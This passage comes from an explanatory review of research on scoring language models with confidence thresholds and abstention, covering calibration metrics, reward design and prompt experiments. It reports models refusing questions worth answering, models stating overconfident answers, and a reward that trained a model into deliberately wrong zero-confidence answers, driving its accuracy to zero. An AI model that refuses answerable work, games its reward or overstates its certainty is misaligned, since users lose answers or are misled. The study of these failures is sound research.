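Exams are a precedent for announcing a penalty, but they provide little evidence about how people respond to high thresholds. Nearly all the results above come from multiple-choice questions with few options and penalties that imply a threshold of 50% or less. Certainty-based marking, with cut-offs at 67% and 80%, is closest to the 2025 proposal, but students whose confidence is below those cut-offs still answer.

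The main reason for abandoning penalties on the SAT doesn't apply to language models. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar argument for number-right scoring. The argument assumes that a test should measure all of a student's knowledge, including what the student isn't confident enough to use, so differences in caution distort the result. A stated threshold is meant to test whether a model answers only when it should, so the model's caution is part of what the test should measure.

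The fairness problem is also smaller for language models. An exam board can't change how cautious its candidates are, and it can't justify giving a cautious student a lower mark than a bold one who knows no more. Developers can train a model to answer more or less often, so they can adjust an overcautious model that ranks below a bolder one.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel's concern about poor judgments of uncertainty does apply to the proposal, and its larger penalties make the concern more serious. On average, an overconfident test-taker who answers with only a 60% chance of being right gains half a point under the quarter-point penalty for a five-option question, but loses 3 points under the 9-point penalty.

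## How does acting on a threshold differ from reporting a probability?

In certainty-based marking, students report how sure they are, whereas a model given a stated threshold only has to answer or abstain. Researchers have tried both approaches with language models. Behavioral calibration concerns whether the model makes the right decision at each threshold. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes with its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.7".

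A model can do well at reporting probabilities and badly at acting on a threshold, or the reverse. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the other 30. If it answers all of them and attaches the correct probability to each, it has reported its confidence perfectly, but at a stated threshold of 0.75 it should have withheld 60 of those answers. The question-and-answer database that replies "I don't know" to any question it doesn't contain never reports a probability, but it abstains whenever it should.

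Kalai and colleagues prefer to test decisions, partly because stated probabilities can sound unnatural. Their example is a response that gives a birthday with 1/365 certainty. Testing decisions also avoids relying on the probability a model assigns to one wording of an answer. That probability is a poor guide to the model's chance of being right, because a correct answer can be phrased in a huge number of ways.

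A reported probability, if accurate, gives the user more information than a decision to answer or abstain. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* warns that a model claiming 95% certainty when it is right half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users get no signal to seek a second opinion.

### Why low calibration error doesn't mean few hallucinations

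Researchers usually judge reported probabilities by their calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's stated confidence is 70% on each of 50 answers and 35 are correct, the gap for that group is zero.

Suppose a model answers every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its hallucination rate is 100% if every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. So a benchmark that publishes calibration error next to accuracy, as Humanity's Last Exam does, still doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates.

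Calibration error can also be zero when the probabilities are useless for deciding which questions to answer. A model that gets 62 of 100 questions right and reports 62% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it would answer all 100 questions at any threshold below 62% and none at any threshold above it. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for this model, no better than chance, and 1 for a model that always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

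### How to audit decisions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, set four objectives for a model's decisions:

- A single model should adjust to any threshold without retraining.
- At a threshold of 0, it should be at least as accurate as a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.
- Its hallucinations should become rarer as the threshold rises, ideally approaching zero as t approaches 1.
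- Its decisions should pass two numerical tests, one on the questions it answers and one on those it declines.

The model's accuracy must be at least the threshold t on the questions it answers, and the share it would have got right must be below t on the questions it declines. Testers can check the second condition by asking the same questions at a threshold of 0, which shows what the model would have answered.

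In the 100-question example, a model that follows a threshold of 0.5 answers 70 questions and gets 56 (80%) right. It would have got only 6 (20%) of the 30 declined questions right, so it passes both tests. At the same threshold, a model that declines everything fails the second test because it would have got 62% of the questions right. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that answers everything fails the first test because it gets only 62% right.

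Both tests use averages, so a model can pass them despite making some bad decisions. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, a model answers only the 40 safest questions and gets 95% of them right. It would have got 24 of the other 60 right, or 40%. It passes both tests, even though it declined 30 questions on which it had a 60% chance of being right.

Wu and colleagues summarize a model's performance with SNR gain. They divide its average number of right answers across all thresholds by its average number of wrong answers, compare this ratio with the ratio at a threshold of 0, and take the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a model that follows every threshold perfectly in the example scores 0.75, while a model that answers everything at 0 but only the 40 safest questions at every other threshold scores 2.45. The ratio rises sharply when a model removes its last few errors and falls only slightly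 when it gives up right answers, so a high SNR gain can reflect too much caution.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* uses two measures that together detect this. The first, average overconfidence, is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the threshold, averaged over thresholds. For example, a model that gets 70% of its answers right at a threshold of 0.9 has a shortfall of 0.2. Accuracy above the threshold counts as no shortfall. If the model answers nothing, the researchers set its accuracy to zero, so it can't get a perfect result by always abstaining.

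The second measure, called Score, gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over all questions and thresholds. These are the 2025 proposal's points multiplied by 1 − t, which keeps the highest thresholds from dominating the average. The table shows both measures for the 100 questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

| What the model answers | Average overconfidence | Score |
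| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 questions | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| Always the 70 it is likeliest to get right | 0.025 | 0.184 |
| Always the 40 it is likeliest to get right | 0 | 0.165 |
| Only questions with q above t | 0 | 0.233 |

The always-cautious model in the third row has no overconfidence, like the model that follows the thresholds. Only its lower Score shows that it declines too often at thresholds of 0 and 0.5.

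### From thresholds to a score for confidence

A simple program outside the model can turn a reported probability p into a decision by comparing it with the threshold t. The program returns the model's answer if p is at least t and "I don't know" otherwise. The introduction to Wu and colleagues' paper reverses this rule, but their method section states it correctly. The rule is close to Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases.

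Wu and colleagues used this outside rule to turn threshold scoring into a reward for reported confidence. They first rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Multiplying the 2025 scores by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 gives the same points, so the best decision at each threshold stays the same, as with partial credit.

Next, they averaged the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. The program answers at every threshold below p. Those thresholds make up a fraction p of the range, so they contribute p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong. At the thresholds above p, the program abstains, and the integral of 2t − 1 from p to 1 is p − p². The total is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If "correct" stands for 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average reward is

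2p × correct − p².

If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model reports p, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². The squared difference is zero only when p equals q, so reporting the true probability earns the most. With a true chance of 60%, a report of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, a report of 0.9 earns 0.27 and a report of 1 earns 0.2.

The reward can also take the form correct − (p − correct)². The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% has a perfect Brier score but earns a reward of 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, an honest report earns q² on average, so a model always gains by giving an answer that is more likely to be right.

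Weighting the thresholds differently produces different scoring rules. Averaging the 2025 proposal's points without rescaling gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the penalty for an error grows without limit as p approaches 1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under mild conditions, any weighting that gives every threshold some weight makes the true probability the single best report. Such a weighting also never gives a less accurate answer a higher expected score. Testing decisions at many thresholds and rewarding honest probabilities therefore create the same incentives, as long as something applies the threshold to the reported probability.

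### Training models to report a probability

Damani and colleagues had already arrived at the same reward in a different way, by adding a Brier penalty to the usual right-or-wrong reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence between 0 and 1.

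Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, with some of the relevant passages removed. With RLCR, it answered 62.1% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 when trained on right-or-wrong rewards alone. On six other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with right-or-wrong rewards. Using a second model trained only to judge the first model's answers gave calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but it requires running two large models.

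Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. But the RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar datasets. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

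RLCR on its own doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers much, because the model still answers every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* therefore added the outside rule and tested the result at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the larger of two, the Score over eight benchmarks was 0.236, compared with 0.195 for a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

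The rule helped that model very little on the obscure facts of SimpleQA Verified, where it could answer only 8.9% of the questions correctly. Its Score was −0.311, compared with the −0.361 it would have had by answering everything. Its stated confidence must usually have been high even when it was wrong. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, had a Score of −0.094 on the same test, so the larger model wasn't better at deciding when to answer here.

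The small model was instead too cautious on easier material. Its average overconfidence was 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks, including grade-school math, where it got 93% right. A model gets this score if it meets every threshold up to 0.8 and answers nothing at 0.9. The small model had apparently never reported 90% confidence on those benchmarks, so the measure counted its caution as overconfidence.

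With the outside rule, the user can change the threshold without asking the question again, and the program always applies it exactly. But if the model reports confidence in coarse steps, nearby thresholds can have the same effect. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 led to identical decisions.

### Stated confidence and the critic

Wu and colleagues first trained a model on stated thresholds, but the thresholds had little effect on its behavior. They then turned to reported confidence, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems with the averaged reward derived above. They also tried to obtain a probability without asking the model for one. PPO, their reinforcement learning method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this prediction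 estimates the chance of being right. The researchers read it off at the end of each response.

The evaluation used BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and compared the models with larger ones that were only prompted to state a confidence. It used a smoothed version of the usual calibration error.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
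| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong rewards, stated | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong rewards, critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |

The small trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems and had the advantage of training on the kind of problem in the test. The critic had the lowest calibration error, which suggests that ordinary training already produces useful information about the model's chance of success that the model's own statements don't reflect.

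Wu and colleagues report that their models met or nearly met all four objectives on this test. The outside rule guarantees part of that result, because raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, and at a threshold of 0 the program lets every answer through. The two tests on answered and declined questions are more informative because they depend on whether the probabilities are accurate.

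The math-trained models did less well on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.459, down from 0.821 before training, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The critic's calibration error was 0.665. Wu and colleagues describe the stated-confidence result as comparable to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The figures support some transfer, but Grok-4's calibration error was clearly lower, at 0.307. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means it still greatly overstated its chances of being right.

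### When rewarding calibration lowers accuracy

A badly designed reward can produce a model close to the one that is always wrong and always reports 0%. If training uses only the Brier penalty, a wrong answer with 0% confidence incurs no penalty, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average. Adding a reward for right answers fixes this only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still scores higher on average than an honest answer whose chance of being right is below 50%.

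Tan and colleagues compared such rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed and on medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, a math dataset. When the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns more than an honest attempt.

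| Reward | Sure error earns more below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus double Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
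| 2025 points averaged without rescaling | never | 61.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counted as wrong. The model had therefore stopped attempting questions that it could have got right, and its lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that it had started making things up.

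Bad incentives didn't always have this effect. On BigMath, another math dataset, the double penalty barely changed accuracy. Tan and colleagues also note that Damani and colleagues had tried similarly flawed rewards without finding clear evidence of the problem. The reward in the last row never favors a wrong answer, yet accuracy on DeepMath still fell from 39.4% to 22.6%. RLCR's reward performed better in these experiments, which supports training with the rescaled average rather than the original penalties.

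Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. Across three small models, stated confidence generally shifted in the intended direction, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were in the wrong format. A developer who expects users to set high thresholds, where errors do the most harm, could choose a reward that favors underconfidence.

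## Do models follow a threshold that is only stated in the prompt?

Models mostly don't follow a threshold that is only stated in the prompt, or don't follow it closely. Several research groups have tested whether models with no training for the task adjust how often they answer when the prompt states a threshold or a penalty. Telling a model about a penalty usually makes it decline a few more questions. But in most of these tests, a larger penalty or a higher threshold changed the model's behavior much less than it should have, and the wording of the prompt often mattered more than the number in it.

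### How much do the stakes matter?

Kalai and colleagues named one earlier test that put explicit penalties in its prompts, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025). It tested the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on four-option questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a broad test of academic knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, asked the model to maximize its score, and let it refuse by replying "N".

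Refusing scored 0, so if a right answer gains R points and a wrong one loses L, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the chance of being right is above L/(R + L).

| Points for right, wrong | Threshold | Average from a blind guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, −8 | 0.89 | −5.75 |
| 1, −4 | 0.80 | −2.75 |
| 4, −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8, −1 | 0.11 | 1.25 |

A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so at thresholds of 0.20 and 0.11 the best policy is to answer every question.

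The next table gives the six models' average scores as a share of the maximum possible score. The prompt for the first row mentioned neither the points nor the option to refuse. The last two rows come from attempts to help the models by splitting the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and work out whether answering is worthwhile.

| Prompt | MedQA, t = 0.89 | MMLU, t = 0.89 | GPQA, t = 0.89 | GPQA, t = 0.11 |
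| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scoring rule | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Scoring rule | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Rule, three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Rule, three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

At a threshold of 0.89, stating the rule in the prompt raised the models' average score on GPQA only slightly, from −3.66 to −3.47. They could have scored 0 by refusing every question. A score of −3.66 corresponds to answering about 48% of the questions correctly, so few answers can have deserved 89% confidence. At a threshold of 0.11, the models made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions and scoring slightly lower than they did without the rule.

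Wu, Tam and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never raise a model's score, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

Newer models have not done much better with larger penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and the penalty for an error ranged up to 100 points. Penalties from 0.1 to 100 imply confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. The questions came from grade-school math, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult academic questions) and the hardest part of GPQA.

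The share of questions that the models declined stayed nearly flat as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered almost every question, even at penalties where they should have declined most of them. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right.

The prompt may have contributed to the result because it gave the penalty but not the threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. It also included the instruction "provide your best answer", which the models could have read as a request to answer. The newest commercial models in these tests are the smaller and cheaper ones in their families, so the strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently.

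### Paying for abstention

A prompt can also offer points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. A model with a chance q of being right earns 2q − 1 points on average by answering, so it scores more by answering than by abstaining only when q is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as always telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

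The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and works. The table compares the full prompt with a plain request to answer.

| Model | Coverage, plain | Coverage, full prompt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, full prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 56% | 53% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 71% | 44% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 45% | 68% | 52% |

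The last two columns give wrong answers as a share of the questions each model answered. All three models declined far more often with the full prompt, mostly on questions they would have answered wrongly. After each abstention, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess. The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini's guesses were right about 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the answers it had chosen to give.

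However, none of the models met the standard that the payoffs imply. A model that answers only when q is above 0.7 should get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini's results come to about 0.34 points per question and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's to about 0.37, less than the 0.4 that either would have earned by saying "I don't know" to every question.

The payoffs account for only part of the improvement. When Zong and colleagues removed them but kept the rest of the prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76%, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Removing the five principles had nearly as large an effect, with coverage of 68% and 42% of answers wrong. The principles contain no numbers, so much of the change came from a general encouragement to be careful.

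The clearest evidence on the numbers comes from a test of GPT-5 mini without the principles, in which Zong and colleagues made one payoff at a time extreme. Coverage in the table below is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
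| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 changed GPT-5 mini's behavior very little. It should have gone from answering when 70% sure to answering only when almost certain, but more than 40% of its answers were still wrong. It answered less often when the reward for abstaining rose to 40 points, but it still answered about 43% of the questions, even though no answer could earn more than 1 point.

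### When one line matters more than the threshold

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive training stages. The prompt stated the scoring in its partial-credit form, in which an abstention earns t points. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

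Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

Moon's comparison across thresholds shows that the models had not learned to respect the threshold, although a tester who compared only the two prompts at 0.75 might conclude that they had. The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. The least consistent of the 12 versions declined 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one.

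Moon suggests that offering any reward for abstention may matter more than the size of the reward. That would reconcile these results with those of Zong and colleagues, whose models declined to answer more often once the prompt offered points for doing so. Moon's prompts always offered a reward and varied only its size, from 0.5 to 0.9.

### GPT-4o's unstated threshold

Models seem to use something like a threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o and three open models in four phases. They gave each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options, one correct.

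In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to its choice. They then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The researchers estimated from these choices that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That point was 74% for DeepSeek's model and 38% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

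The tendency is gradual, with no sharp cut-off. Ten more points of confidence reduced GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The 77% would probably have been lower with a less alarming prompt. The prompt used warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention, rather than only correlating with it, by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining with its activity on 25 where it hardly did. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without this change. Shifting the activity toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%,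 and shifting it toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The experiment shows that researchers can adjust something inside the model that controls abstention, but it is less certain that this is purely confidence in an answer. They picked the two sets of questions partly by how strongly the model favored the abstain option, so the adjustment may also have included a general inclination to abstain.

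The fourth phase tested stated thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompt told the model to rate its chance of being right without writing the number, then to answer if the rating was above the threshold and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The prompt mentioned no points or penalties.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold influenced its choices about as strongly as its confidence did. But it was far too cautious at low thresholds. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of about 46%. The fitted curve implies that at 60% confidence, it was equally likely to do either at a threshold of only about 10%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions when the threshold was 10%, even though a blind guess among four options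 has a 25% chance of being right.

DeepSeek's model was closer to the rule on average. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 76%. But its choices changed so gradually as the threshold rose that it still made many errors. According to the fitted curve, at 80% confidence it would wrongly abstain about a third of the time at a threshold of 50% and wrongly answer about 40% of the time at a threshold of 90%.

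It isn't clear why the threshold mattered here but had so little effect elsewhere. This prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, so the model did not have to derive it from a penalty. It also made the model consider its confidence first, and it presented abstention as asking for help. The researchers did not test these features separately.

### Does the model know how likely it is to be right?

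A model can miss the best policy because it misjudges its own accuracy, fails to turn a reasonable judgment into the right decision, or disregards the threshold. Some of the experiments help tell these causes apart.

Wang and colleagues recorded each model's stated confidence along with its decision, so they could calculate how the model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to that confidence. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. Scores are average points multiplied by 1 − t, as in the Score measure described earlier, and declining every question scores 0.

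| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied to stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The gap between the two scores shows how much a model lost by not acting on its stated confidence. Any negative score left in the last column comes from overconfidence. For GPT-5-mini, most of the loss disappears when a program decides whether to answer. Qwen3-Next still scores well below 0 because it reported near-certainty on questions it mostly got wrong.

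A model can score near 0 without good self-knowledge. Penalties of 10 or more imply thresholds above 90%, and GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, so the program declined nearly every question for it.

Stated confidence may not be an estimate of accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later answer or abstain substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held for four models that reason before answering and four that don't. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

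This result and Wang and colleagues' finding that models' decisions often disagreed with their stated confidence can both be true. A model may decline the questions it is least confident about and still keep the same cut-off when the penalty rises from 1 point to 100.

A model's decisions about whether to answer can also contain information that its stated confidence lacks, so applying the threshold outside the model does not always work better than letting the model decide. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt with a simpler method that kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of answers were wrong with the simpler method and 36% with the full prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the simpler method did worse, with 57% of answers wrong compared with 52%.

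Estimates of accuracy also transfer poorly between subjects. Moon asked each small model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into a probability that the answer was right. Moon then applied the threshold to these estimates instead of leaving the decision to the model. With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied to PopQA, this method scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than the models' own decisions did with the "I abstain" line.

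### Can it turn confidence into a decision?

Wu, Tam and colleagues also tested the decision to answer or refuse separately from knowledge. The model had to pick one of four boxes or refuse, with the same payoffs as before and no information about which box was right. They wrote 100 versions of this gamble so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. When a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. With the same payoffs, they had refused at most 42% of the GPQA questions.

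So these models could weigh a gamble when that was the whole task, but they often failed to do so when they also had a question to answer. Their written reasoning supports this explanation. In one sample, a model with 95% confidence stood to gain 1 point for a correct answer and lose 8 for a wrong one. It declined to answer because the possible loss seemed too large, but it didn't calculate the expected score. It should have answered, since answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

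Splitting the task into three separate prompts made the models calculate expected values much more often and produced the large gains in the last row of the earlier table. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did neither. Separate prompts also helped reasoning models. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, OpenAI's o3-mini improved from −1.74 when told only the rule to −0.52 with separate prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.41 to −0.23.

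Some of this gain may come only from models being more cautious. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05, which is still no better than refusing every question. But its score on MedQA rose from 0.16 to 0.48, which a model can't achieve by refusing everything. At the two low thresholds, the separate prompts lowered the average scores because models kept refusing questions that were worth a guess. Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend not offering the option to refuse when guessing would score better on average.

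The decision step also depended on the quality of the confidence estimate. The researchers asked a model to judge its answer, showing it either the chosen letter alone or the letter with the model's reasoning. Including the reasoning made the model more overconfident. Showing only the letter gave the better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Moon's small models had trouble following a threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Better confidence estimates would not have helped these models much, because they barely used the probability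 they were given.

### Does it take the number into account?

Ignoring a threshold and misapplying it look alike in a model's outputs. Rewording the instruction is one way to tell them apart. If the model starts to respond to the number when only the phrasing changes, it was already able to use the threshold.

In the fourth phase of the DeepMind experiment, Gemma 3 27B was first given the wording used for GPT-4o. It abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. They ran their main test with the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold, and with it the threshold became the strongest influence on Gemma's choices. Because they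 selected this wording for its effect, the result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold when given a favorable prompt, but not that it usually would.

Rewording the prompt doesn't always make models follow the threshold. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low to avoid the penalty, but abstention hardly changed. They see this as a deep-seated habit of answering. Such a habit would fit the incentives in training and testing that Kalai and colleagues describe, but the experiment doesn't show where it comes from. Other researchers have instead tried to train models to follow the threshold.

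Gemma would have seemed to ignore thresholds if it had been tested only with the first prompt, but it seemed to mostly follow them with the chosen paraphrase. If a benchmark uses the same wording for every model, its ranking will therefore partly reflect which models respond to that wording.

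## Can a model be trained to follow any stated threshold?

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), a ByteDance team trained models that decline more questions as the threshold in the prompt rises. The models come close to meeting the thresholds on most math and reading questions but miss them badly on obscure facts. Another ByteDance group had tried the same thing ten months earlier and failed, and the new paper traces that failure mainly to one step in the training algorithm.

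### The attempt that failed

Wu and colleagues followed the 2025 proposal almost exactly. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and used the proposal's points as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition math problems and tested it at six points during training on the 2024 AIME, a selective American math contest.

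The stated threshold had almost no effect on how often the model declined to answer, though training did make wrong answers rarer. At t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, the model declined so many problems that it often solved fewer than a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. At t = 1, where it should answer only if certain, it still gave wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy, so they used reported confidence instead.

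### How the penalty disappears

Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, the method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Its standard version gives each response an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures the spread of rewards in the group. Dividing by it keeps the advantages at a similar size across groups. This is a problem here because the model learns how cautious to be from the size of the penalty.

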